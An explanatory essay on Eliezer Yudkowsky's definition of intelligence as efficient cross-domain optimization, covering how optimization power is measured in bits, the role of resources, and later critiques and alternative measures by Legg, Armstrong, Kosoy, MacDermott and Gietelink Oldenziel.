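# Intelligence as Optimization Power per Unit of Resources across Domains

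## The definition and how its parts are measured

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization in a series of blog posts in the autumn of 2008. By this definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can steer events into outcomes that it ranks high and that would rarely happen by chance, and can do so with few resources and in many kinds of problem. Consciousness, language and similarity to humans play no part in the definition, so one can in principle apply it to a person, a chess program, a beaver or natural selection.

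Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog, had long been arguing about how quickly machines might improve once they could help design their successors. Their dispute required a way to compare very different minds, and IQ tests only compare people with other people.

Yudkowsky presented the central measure in a September 2008 post, *Optimization*, and developed it further on 27 October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His definition of intelligence is the last of ten numbered remarks in the second post, and he defended it the next day in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He gave a formula for optimization, a rough ratio for efficiency, and only examples for the range of domains.

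### Counting optimization

Yudkowsky's stock example is a Toyota Corolla, which he estimates contains something like $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, so the car's designers had to hit a very small target just to produce something that drives. Most of the arrangements that are vehicles would suit a driver worse than the Corolla does. For example, shuffling the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always leave a car without a working air conditioner. The Corolla and everything at least as good as it therefore make up a minute share of the possibilities. That share includes some better cars, so Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimized but not optimal.

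Putting a number on the size of the target takes two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of the outcomes from worse to better that leaves open by how much each beats the next. The other is a baseline measure, meaning the probabilities of the various outcomes when no optimizer is at work. If there are finitely many outcomes and no reason to favour any of them, one can simply count. Write $x$ for the outcome that the system reached, $P$ for the baseline measure, and $y \succeq x$ for "the system ranks $y$ at least as high as $x$". Then

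$$\text{optimization power}(x) = -\log_2 P(\{\,y : y \succeq x\,\}).$$

To measure optimization power, one adds up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that the system ranks at least as high as the one it reached, then takes minus the base-two logarithm of the sum, which gives a result in bits. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the raw improbabilities soon become unwieldy. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reshufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

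Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, later gave a toy example with eight possible states of the world, X0 to X7. The system assigns them utilities from 0 to 7, and all eight would be equally likely without it.

| State reached | States at least as good | Share of all states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | X7 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | X6, X7 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X5 | X5, X6, X7 | 3/8 | about 1.4 |
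| X4 | X4, X5, X6, X7 | 4/8 | 1 |
| X0 | all eight | 8/8 | 0 |

Each additional bit means the target is half as large. Only the ranking of the states affects the score. Armstrong imagines raising the utility of X7 from 7 to ten trillion. Reaching it still scores 3 bits, because X7 is still one state in eight and no state ranks higher. Bits from unrelated processes add up. A system that hits a quarter of the possibilities in one process (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits) has hit one thirty-second of the joint possibilities, which is 5 bits.

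The score depends on the baseline as much as on the achievement. If the example were changed so that X7 would have come about half the time anyway, a system that brought about X7 would score only one bit. Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised someone who believes no optimizer is present should be by such a good outcome. He infers that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers.

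That inference needs a safeguard, because any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and someone could claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. In the comments on *Optimization*, Hanson raised the general worry that without some limit on which preferences are plausible, one can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Yudkowsky's answer relies on minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor on which the best theory is the one that gives the shortest total description, including the length of the theory itself. Stating what a system prefers and how powerful it is makes the description longer, so the statement is justified only if it shortens the rest of the description by helping to predict what happens next. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a shorter description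 than one that also attributes a desire for heads to the coin.

When a plan's results are uncertain, measuring optimization power requires a utility function, which specifies how much better one outcome is than another as well as how they rank. The measurer then calculates what share of all possible plans has an equal or greater expected utility. This calculation uses the measurer's own probabilities, so if the system has better ones, the measurer will underestimate its power. The sign of this error is that the system keeps doing better than the measurer expected.

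Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can carry out the calculation exactly outside small formal problems. He treats it, like perfect Bayesian updating, as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Within days, his readers raised the separate question of whether the number of bits corresponds to a problem's difficulty at all.

### Charging for resources

In his first comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson said he could not yet see how the quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. A reader of the September post had made the related point that if one ignores time, resources and the number of candidates examined, the best optimization algorithm is usually exhaustive search.

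Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization. He recounts that a senior AI researcher suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's view that lines of code should be counted as lines spent, not lines produced. Yudkowsky likewise treats hardware as a resource the system uses, so he proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used.

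Blind search, which draws candidates at random and keeps the best, shows the effect of dividing by resources. Hitting a target of $n$ bits this way takes about $2^n$ draws on average. A three-bit target takes about 8 draws, which gives 0.375 bits per draw. A twenty-bit target takes about a million draws, which gives roughly 0.00002 bits per draw. A method that reaches the same twenty-bit target after examining a thousand candidates scores about a thousand times better.

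In the next sentence, Yudkowsky mentions an alternative, which is to ask how much prior cognitive optimization it takes to achieve the same result with equal or fewer resources. He does not develop the idea, and it is open to two readings. It may mean that a feat counts for more when building something to match it would take more design work. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later summary by volunteers, instead divides either by the resources needed or by the amount of prior optimization that had to go into the system. A great deal of prior design therefore raises the score on the first reading and lowers it on the second. Both readings consider the making of a system as well as its operation. Yudkowsky had already separated the two in discussing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did the design work once,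 whereas the machine has to search afresh in every game. The terms build cost and running cost mark this difference.

Yudkowsky backed away from the division almost at once. Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and on 29 October, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that it was "handwaving", meant more as a reminder to pay attention to resources than as a way to compute a useful figure. He mainly wanted to keep natural selection from looking as intelligent as human engineers, who in his view would produce far better designs given the same billions of years and number of trials. For that, it is enough to rank systems by how well they do with equal resources. This ranking is only partial, because it doesn't settle which of two systems is more intelligent when one achieves more but also uses more resources.

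### Range of domains

Yudkowsky explains the word "cross-domain" by comparing animals with humans. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's work, but a human engineer can look at both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. A domain is a class of problems that share a structure, such as chess or bridge building. Deep Blue, for example, has great optimization power over chess positions and none over anything else.

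He does not require success in every conceivable domain. Most possible universes are featureless heat baths in which no method of thinking works better than another, and he cites the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results about the limits of any general method, to rule out an intelligence that optimizes in all of them. He describes the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in orderly universes. He looks for the ability to cope with an unfamiliar problem or a slight change in the rules. A tiger will follow a person who runs, hides or climbs a tree, but poisoned meat defeats it because it wasn't designed to learn about poisoned meat.

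Yudkowsky does not quantify breadth in any of the 2008 posts. He gives no list of domains, no weights for them and no rule for combining the bits a system scores in different domains. Comparing a superb chess program with a mediocre all-rounder therefore requires judgement.

### Why improbability and not average utility

The post of 29 October also gives Yudkowsky's criteria for a definition of intelligence, mostly through comparisons with flight. A definition should separate function from form. The Turing test, which a machine passes when people cannot tell it from a human in conversation, seems to him like the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. A definition should also be quantitative, as lift is, so that a builder can tell how far the machine is from leaving the ground. Finally, it should not be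 parochial. He thinks IQ would be about as useful to designers of machines as a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon would have been to the Wright brothers.

He also wanted the definition to allow for creative shortcuts. If intelligence were skill at chess, grabbing the opponent's queen off the board would be cheating. But in real life nothing forbids the equivalent move, and finding it may be clever. This is a reason to rank states of the world rather than scores inside a game.

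The average utility of the outcomes a system achieves is not a suitable measure, because utility has no natural scale. An agent makes exactly the same choices if 3 is added to all its utilities or if they are all multiplied by 5. In Armstrong's example, a system that reaches X6 gets a utility of 6, which becomes 9 after the addition and 30 after the multiplication. Average utility can be used to compare the same system on two occasions if the scale is held fixed, but not to compare systems with different utility functions, since rescaling one of them could reverse the result. The share of states at least as good as X6 is two in eight on all three scales, so the score is always 2 bits. Measuring improbability therefore allows comparison between systems that want different things, but it ignores strength of preference. As the ten-trillion variant shows, a system gets no extra credit for reaching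 the one outcome that it values enormously.

Yudkowsky would have liked an operational test, but he knowingly gave it up because any fixed test defines intelligence too narrowly and so conflicts with the demand about shortcuts. As a last check, he appeals to common sense. The definition should give a very high score to an entity that can build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, but not to one that could not make a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

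### Relatives and later use

Yudkowsky found the definitions closest to his own in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and their own field. He dismissed those from dictionaries and psychologists because they relied on human abilities that they left unexplained, and picked out three from AI.

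The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals. His definition covers goals and resources but not breadth. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, define it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what appears to observers, beforehand, to be an immense search space. Their definition comes closest to Yudkowsky's small target in a large space, and their example can be measured in bits. Dendral, a Stanford program, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. One compound, C20H43N, had 42,867,912 topologically possible structures. Rules about chemical valence cut these to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for mass spectra to 1,284,792, first principles of chemistry to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data to 1. If the initial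 structures were equally likely and the remaining one was correct, that comes to about 25.4 bits, some 20 of them from the last step. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that one could also speed up a blind search 43 million times by running it on 43 million processors. The answer and the number of bits would be the same, and only the resources used would differ.

The two accounts differ on whether intelligence should be measured relative to what the observer knows. Lenat and Feigenbaum joke that intelligence is in the eye of the uninformed beholder. For someone who already knows Dendral's rules, the search space has one member, so there is nothing left to find. Yudkowsky starts from random selection partly to avoid this dependence on the observer. He notes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even those a chimpanzee would hardly ever find, because their own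 minds produce such solutions without noticeable effort.

Legg and Hutter give the third definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They based it on features common to the definitions they had collected. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) formalises it with a measure that leaves out resources. This is a little surprising, because five of the eighteen definitions from AI in their collection mention speed, finite computation or scarce resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still ranks their definition among those closest to a consensus.

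Other definitions also account for resources. Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems using limited resources, and explains that many intellectual tasks become easy if computation is unlimited. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes an "intelligence density", a logarithm divided by the length of the system's description, which for a neural network is the total size of its weights. This has the same form as bits divided by resources, but each value applies only to a single domain. The paper presents that as a merit, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one concept to span many domains.

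Yudkowsky's phrase entered regular use at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, adopted it as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He begins with Legg and Hutter's definition, which he labels the "optimization power" concept. He therefore uses the term to mean a general ability to achieve goals, and doesn't measure it in bits. He then considers two agents that are equally able to shape the world to their preferences, one of which needs far more resources, and concludes that intelligence might be optimization power divided by resources used. He calls this definition imprecise but useful, and defends it by arguing that performance can be observed from outside and is usually what people care about.

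A footnote sketches a more precise version, which measures optimization power over a canonical distribution of preferences and a canonical distribution of environments, with a penalty for resource use. The distributions would settle which domains count and how heavily, which the 2008 posts left open. Muehlhauser would weight them towards human concerns, so that ability in science matters more than ability in abstract painting, and success in the solar system more than success inside a black hole. Those weights are in tension with Yudkowsky's wish for a measure that is not parochial to humans. The footnote also doesn't specify the form of the penalty, so the question that had led Yudkowsky to speak of handwaving remains open.

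Yudkowsky himself restated the definition the same year in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), building it up in three steps: the power to steer the future into preferred regions, which Deep Blue and natural selection both have; generality, which separates humans from bees, beavers and Deep Blue; and speed and computational economy, which separate human engineers from natural selection. He adds that humans may be economical because they can abstract over the search space, but he treats this as a hypothesis about people, not part of the definition. He also warns that he devised the definition for other purposes and that it may not suit the paper's subject, the rate at which machines might improve themselves. For that subject, he thought it wiser to reason about quantities closer to observation, because the historical record seldom shows how narrow a target a search process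 hit.

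## Two ten-million-bit outputs: what counting bits misses

A commenter signing as Toby on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* complained that Yudkowsky had not given a single precise example of his measure, and offered two test tasks. Both require a program to output ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file.

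Only two strings have no differing neighbours: all zeros and all ones. If every string of that length is equally likely at baseline, a program that prints one of them earns

$$-\log_2 \frac{2}{2^{10{,}000{,}000}} = 9{,}999{,}999 \text{ bits}.$$

Far more than two strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores fewer bits than the string of zeros. Toby estimated that its solution space was millions of times larger, but a millionfold increase in acceptable outputs lowers the score by only 20 bits. Even with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ acceptable songs, the score would be nine million bits. Yet a few lines of code can produce the string of zeros, and Toby thought that a program that produced the song would be doing more of the work of intelligence.

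Dividing by resources makes the comparison worse. Any program needs at least one step to print each bit, and no program can score more than ten million bits of optimization power on a task of this size. The program that prints zeros therefore has almost the best possible ratio, while a program that composes music scores lower and uses more resources.

Toby then asked about a program that outputs the solution to a large travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), encoded so that again only two strings qualify. If the strings are as long as in the other tasks, the formula still gives 9,999,999 bits, because it depends only on the sizes of the target and the space.

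### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg had made the general point in September, in a comment on *Optimization*. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure, or if its structure leads the search away from the target. Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave a formula for an easy space. The task is to choose a list of numbers $x$ that maximises minus the length of $x$ as a vector, so the best choice is all zeros. If each number can take 1,000 values, finding the best list is worth about 997 bits for 100 numbers and about ten million bits for a million numbers. Moving every number towards zero solves both.

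Goetz's example also shows that enlarging the space raises the score without making the task harder. Armstrong illustrated this with an agent that prints a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers. The agent prints 0, which scores about 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and about 66 if it is limited to twenty. Likewise, finding the smallest prime above a million scores about 30 bits when the search covers numbers up to a billion and about 40 when it covers numbers up to a trillion, though the answer is the same. The increase is correct if the score measures surprise, because a random twenty-digit printer is much less likely to print 0 than a ten-digit one, but it is wrong as a measure of the agent's ability, because the agent did the same thing both times.

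A comment in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong thread, compares two problems with search spaces of the same size. In the first, a program is given two numbers $x$ and $z$ and can find the $y$ for which $x + y = z$ by subtracting. In the second, the Boolean satisfiability problem, it is given a logical formula and must look for an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true. No known method is fast on every formula. If the numbers are 100 bits long and the formula has 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, a random guess succeeds with probability $2^{-100}$ in both cases, so both successes score 100 bits. The commenter concluded that the measure rates bc, a simple calculator program, as highly as a device that could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

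A defender of the measure in the same thread argued that it already accounts for limited resources, because a program that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores zero. This separates satisfiability solvers that finish from those that don't, but a solver that finishes still scores no higher than a calculator.

### Difficulty, optimization power and intelligence

Yudkowsky accepted the scores but rejected the conclusion. In his reply to Toby under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he said that the string of zeros looks simple because people invent a short program for it without noticing the effort. A duller mind might have to labour over every bit, or might not know how to use an all-or-nothing verdict to choose individual bits, yet find it very easy to sing MP3s. If the solver could only submit random strings to a black box that accepted or rejected them, the string of zeros would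 be harder to find than the song. Yudkowsky concluded that Toby was not measuring the raw difficulty of optimization.

Toby replied that this changes the problem. A tester that only accepts or rejects does favour the song. But if the tester grades each attempt and the solver can learn from the grades, the uniform string is again much easier. Suppose the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits differ. Flipping every bit from some position to the end of the string changes whether exactly one pair differs, so a solver that tries this at each position and keeps the improvements finishes in under ten million trials. Blind guessing would take about $2^{9{,}999{,}999}$ trials. No comparably simple procedure is known for songs.

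In his answer to Legg under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky goes further, relating how difficult a task seems to the skill of the person judging it. He imagined a far better programmer, for whom writing a chess program like Deep Blue would be as easy as computing the Fibonacci sequence. That programmer would give Deep Blue little credit, but the program would be just as strong at chess. Following a slope downhill likewise seems trivial to a modern programmer but would have seemed much harder to Archimedes.

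He therefore thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, which was the more powerful optimizer, and not with its programmers. Kasparov had to exert himself in every game, whereas the programmers did their work when they built the machine. The programmers, perhaps together with the economy that built their hardware, should be compared with natural selection. A program that seems straightforward to its author still steers events while the author rests, just as the brainstem regulates a person's breathing and heartbeat without the person finding it difficult.

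When Legg was not satisfied, Yudkowsky explicitly distinguished difficulty, optimization power and intelligence. The difficulty of a problem is the mental effort that solving it seems to require, which depends on how intelligent the solver already is. Optimization power is what the solver exerts on the outcome. Intelligence differs from optimization power because how much a system can accomplish also depends on the resources it starts with. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he adds that "impressiveness" has to be built from optimization power and facts about how humans search, so people who start from impressiveness are treating a complicated quantity as basic.

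He also denied that a space has an inherent easiness. On a smooth slope, he wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, natural selection would take small steps, whereas a human would look at the first and second derivatives and jump ahead. He asked which of the two showed how easy the space really was. He chose random selection as the base case because it is the only one that does not assume a particular searcher.

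Legg said that most of this was familiar from his own work on defining machine intelligence, and that it did not answer his objection. He thought only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorems could deny that the measure fails. Those theorems say that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, and in that setting only the size of a target would matter. In his last comment, he returned to Yudkowsky's stated purpose in *Optimization*, which was to quantify "the power of a mind or mindlike process". If the measure did that, a high score should indicate a powerful mind, but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware gets an enormous score on problems like Goetz's.

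Legg is right about that sentence. A program that moves numbers towards zero is not a powerful mind, however one describes difficulty, so the number of bits alone cannot measure a mind's power. Yudkowsky does show that difficulty depends on who is searching, and that one cannot dismiss a program's effect on the world because its author found it easy to write. This supports using the measure to describe how improbable an outcome would be without the system, but not to describe the system's ability. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this a few weeks later, when he told Hanson under *Measuring Optimization Power* that he did not directly equate intelligence with bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

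Yudkowsky's principle about message length resolves the problem of Toby's uniform string. "It prints zeros" is a shorter description than one that attributes to the program a preference for matching neighbours and the power to satisfy it, so there is no reason to call the program an optimizer. Yudkowsky made this point to Toby when he remarked that it is more natural to speak of optimized performance on several problems than on one. Goetz's problem is harder to resolve this way. A program that moves any starting list towards zero reaches the same goal from many starting points, which is Yudkowsky's condition for calling something an optimization process. His definition has to rely on the requirement of many domains to keep such a program from counting as highly intelligent, because the program's efficiency only raises its score.

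### Weighting outputs by the length of their programs

Another option is to drop the assumption that all outputs are equally likely. A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky how he would choose a measure, since real-world solutions are not discrete and one cannot simply count them. The problem arises even in simple cases. Suppose that a system prefers larger squares and can make one with sides of up to one metre, but makes one with sides of half a metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the possible squares are at least as good, and the system scores 1 bit. If all areas are equally likely, three quarters are at least as good, and it scores about 0.4 bits.

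Readers of *Optimization* had also discussed changing the measure. Andy ("the Programmer") suggested transforming hard spaces into easy ones so that the targets would be comparable. Legg replied that listing the points from best to worst always makes the best one trivial to find, but that whoever made the list has already solved the problem. Another reader pointed out that such a transformation amounts to using a different measure on the original space. Yudkowsky then described the measure implied by a search. Someone looking for lost keys starts with the places that are likeliest or easiest to check, and one can treat the order of search as a measure that gives the most weight to the places searched first. Obvious solutions then have high probability and earn few bits. If the searcher's measure gives the string of zeros a probability of one half, printing it earns at most one bit. Yudkowsky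 worried that by this point the person measuring has brought their own intelligence into the problem.

Program length offers a less personal standard. In his reply to Toby, Yudkowsky said that the program for the uniform string appears very early in the ordering of possible programs, and one can turn that remark into a baseline measure. On a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, each program gets a probability of about one half to the power of its length in bits. An output's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that produce it. The shortest of them contributes the most, and its length is the output's Kolmogorov complexity.

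The string of zeros now scores very few bits. A program for it needs an instruction to repeat a zero and the number of repetitions, and ten million takes 24 binary digits to write down. With some extra bits to mark where the number ends, the score is at most a few dozen bits plus the length of the instruction, which depends on the computer. A program's length can differ between two universal computers by up to the length of a translator between them, which is the same for all programs but can be large. One could even design a computer on which a single short instruction prints ten million zeros, or a given song. Hibbard (2008) showed that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a related weakness, and is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of universal computer.

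The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy applies the same idea to policies, which are rules for choosing actions in response to observations. She has said that Yudkowsky's measure with this kind of baseline is essentially the computationally unbounded version of her own definition of goal-directed intelligence, once one fixes the utility function and the prior probabilities of environments. Her definition also corrects for the complexity of the utility function. In a simplified form, with $\pi$ for the policy, $U$ for the utility function and $K(U)$ for the length of its shortest description,

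$$g(\pi) \approx -\log_2 \Pr\big(\text{a random program does at least as well as } \pi \text{ by } U\big) - K(U).$$

The correction removes credit a system would otherwise get merely for having a complicated goal. Suppose the goal is to output one particular string recorded from ten million coin tosses. Only one string qualifies, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can produce it, so a program that stores the string scores about ten million bits before the correction. Describing the goal also takes about ten million bits, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing. Yudkowsky wanted the same safeguard against someone who reads a preference into thirty coin tosses after the event.

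But the unbounded version subtracts too much. For any goal that a program can evaluate, and any finite list of possible outputs, a program can try every output and keep the best. This program consists of the description of the goal and a short loop, so its length is $K(U)$ plus a constant. No system can produce a better output from the list, so none can score more than that constant once $K(U)$ has been subtracted. This applies to Toby's song as well as to the string of zeros, provided someone can write down what makes a song pleasant. It also applies to satisfiability. A program that tries all the assignments is only slightly longer than one that subtracts numbers, so an excellent satisfiability solver and a calculator again score about the same.

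A program that tries every assignment is short but far too slow. A formula with 100 variables has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ assignments, and checking a billion per second could take about 40 trillion years. The baseline measure therefore needs a time limit, so that it counts only programs that finish in time. A short program can still do subtraction within the limit. For satisfiability, a program must either use cleverer methods or store an astronomical number of answers, so the score rises with the length of such programs.

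| Task | All outputs equally likely | Weighted by program length | Weighted by program length, with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million identical bits | 9,999,999 bits | A few dozen bits plus a constant | About the same |
| Subtraction, 100-bit numbers | 100 bits for each answer | Short program | Short program |
| Satisfiability, 100 variables and one solution | 100 bits for each answer | Short program that tries everything | Length of the shortest solver that is fast enough, which nobody knows |

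The time limit affects the results as much as the choice of computer does. With ten variables there are only 1,024 assignments, so a program can try them all within any sensible limit, and satisfiability looks easy. One could avoid a sharp cutoff by adding one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time, but that rate is also a choice. Either way, resources become part of the measure of optimization, whereas Yudkowsky measured optimization separately and then divided by resources. Counting outcomes is also no longer enough, because one must know which short, fast programs would have done as well. Still, the measure ranks Toby's tasks and the satisfiability example in the order that Yudkowsky's critics expected.

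### Measures that use utility

These repairs change the baseline but not the preference ordering, which Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel worked on in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May 2023). They hoped to give optimization a standard unit with useful properties, as Claude Shannon had done for information. They wanted a measure that would depend on how much better one outcome is than another, but would not change when someone rescales the utilities or adds a constant to them.

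Their first attempt replaces the share of probability by a share of expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome. Write $p$ for the baseline probabilities, $u$ for utility and $u_{\min}$ for the utility of the worst outcome. The score for reaching $x$ is

$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y:\,u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}.$$

In Armstrong's example, where eight equally likely states have utilities from 0 to 7, the best state has 7 of the 28 total units of utility. Reaching it scores 2 bits, compared with 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel abandoned this formula because inventing a terrible but impossible outcome changes the score. They say this can make the score arbitrarily low, but in the eight-state example, adding an impossible state with a utility of −1,000 raises the best state's score from 2 bits to about 2.995.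 As the imaginary state gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's 3 bits, because the differences between the real states become negligible. The objection still holds in another form, because an impossible outcome can cancel the information that the formula was supposed to add.

They also considered John Wentworth's proposal to make each outcome's probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is its utility. Maximising expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to encode the outcomes with a code designed for those probabilities. But these bits are just units of utility. If one action has one more unit of expected utility than another, its outcomes take one fewer bit to encode on average, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

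In August 2023 they formalized their requirements in *Optimisation Measures*. The score should vary continuously and should not depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities. It should be zero when expected utility is the same as at baseline and rise whenever expected utility rises. For an action with uncertain results, it should be the average of the scores of the possible results. They also asked for a measure that was "interesting and not weird", which they left informal.

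They proved that a measure meets all the formal requirements only if it is the expected value of a utility function, rescaled so that the baseline has an expected value of zero. One example is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This measure meets every formal requirement but adds no information beyond expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the theorem moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets the other requirements. It doesn't prove that such a measure is impossible, because "interesting" has no definition and a subtler rescaling might still be useful.

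Yudkowsky's measure fails several of the requirements. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely at baseline. One action always brings about the middle outcome, so it has an expected utility of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. Another brings about the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores about 0.79 bits on average. A system that leaves everything to chance also gets a positive average score, about 1.1 bits in the eight-state example. These results matter less for Yudkowsky's original use, since he applied the measure to outcomes and said that uncertain plans need a utility function.

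Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about averages. He proposed scoring a system by the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the one it achieved, so a system gets no credit for changes that do not help it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. In their order, a system that is certain to reach the best of the eight states scores infinitely many bits, because it rules out seven states that the baseline allows. The reverse order gives the familiar 3 bits.

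Neither order helps with Toby's example. If all strings are equally likely at baseline, always printing identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits in one order and infinity in the other. The 2023 measures all take the baseline as given, and a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* said finding the right one was "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of what we wanted to know about how hard it is to get one. Another commenter was troubled that the score depends on the observer's knowledge, since someone who knew everything would never be surprised by an optimizer.

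One reply to this worry used the example of a room-tidying robot. If the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, a tidy room gives the robot 11 bits, even if the observer is certain the robot will succeed, because the probability is for a room with no robot in it. This answers the objection about surprise wherever one can make the comparison, for instance by setting up the same messy room twice. Outside such experiments, it is less clear what to hold fixed. *Meaning & Agency*, a December 2023 post that a reader quoted under *Optimisation Measures*, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport. The baseline has the friend turning at random at each junction, but the visitor doesn't believe the friend will do this and expects to arrive on time whichever turns the friend takes. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is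 trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else about the city, the car and the roads. According to the post, any general procedure for doing this would probably have to include a way of detecting agents. In that case, the measure could be used to check agents already identified, but not to find them.

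## An idiot king and a brilliant peasant: power without intelligence

Armstrong pointed out in May 2012 that, even when everyone agrees on the baseline, a system can score high mostly because of the resources it has, rather than how well it uses them. Yudkowsky's formula scores the outcome a system actually brings about, so an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. The king gets a palace by asking for one, while the peasant, however well he plans, gets a slightly better hut. Similarly, Armstrong noted that a naive search program running across the whole internet has more optimization power than a much better program on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War.

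Armstrong saw no drawback in this, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances, and kings are powerful. One reader disagreed and wanted a concept that describes the system apart from its surroundings, so that people could then ask how dangerous the system would be in a given environment. Yudkowsky calls the first concept optimization power, which depends on the surroundings, and the second intelligence, which is meant to be what remains after allowing for them.

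This was also Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson, who had asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power. The next day, he wrote that better generalship can make up for a smaller army, and better technology for a tiny one, but that even a suitcase nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of matter. If two equally intelligent sides fight with different resources, the wealthier side usually wins. Outcomes depend on resources and on skill in using them. Anyone who credits the whole outcome to intelligence has to conclude that inheriting a fortune makes people more intelligent. Accounting for resources is supposed to prevent this mistake, but some resources are much easier to account for than others.

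### Lost limbs and missing energy

Nominull, a reader of *Optimization*, thought it strange to define intelligence by the ability to shape the world, because under that definition a man who lost his limbs would immediately become much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose optimization power, whereas intelligence is the efficient use of time, computation, memory, senses and motor abilities, and limbs are motor resources. Someone who could still shape the world as he wished without limbs would have to be very intelligent.

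This works as long as the man can still do something. He achieves less, but with fewer resources, so his efficiency need not fall. It fails if he is completely paralysed and cannot even signal, because he then achieves nothing and his efficiency is zero whatever his resources. Yudkowsky's readers raised the same problem for machines, such as a brilliant AI with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, robot arm or human contact. One asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved the pieces for it. Another asked how anyone could then tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box, and a third joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player that had no way to communicate. The joke is fair, since a system with no outputs gives no evidence of intelligence. But the division gives both the paralysed man and the tree a score of zero, and a lack of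 evidence does not justify that score.

A reader named Will proposed a harder case under *Optimization*. Two identical computers with identical software are locked underground on the moon, but only one has enough chemical energy and heat nearby to work its way up to fusion power and escape. Counting the energy as part of the optimizer makes the two different systems, while counting it as part of the surroundings means that identical systems differ in power. Will asked how much of the universe one must include before the question has a single answer. He had already noted that he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that the edges are blurred and said this was one reason he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers. Building a nuclear power plant, for example,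 takes an economy and a history of science as well as a construction crew.

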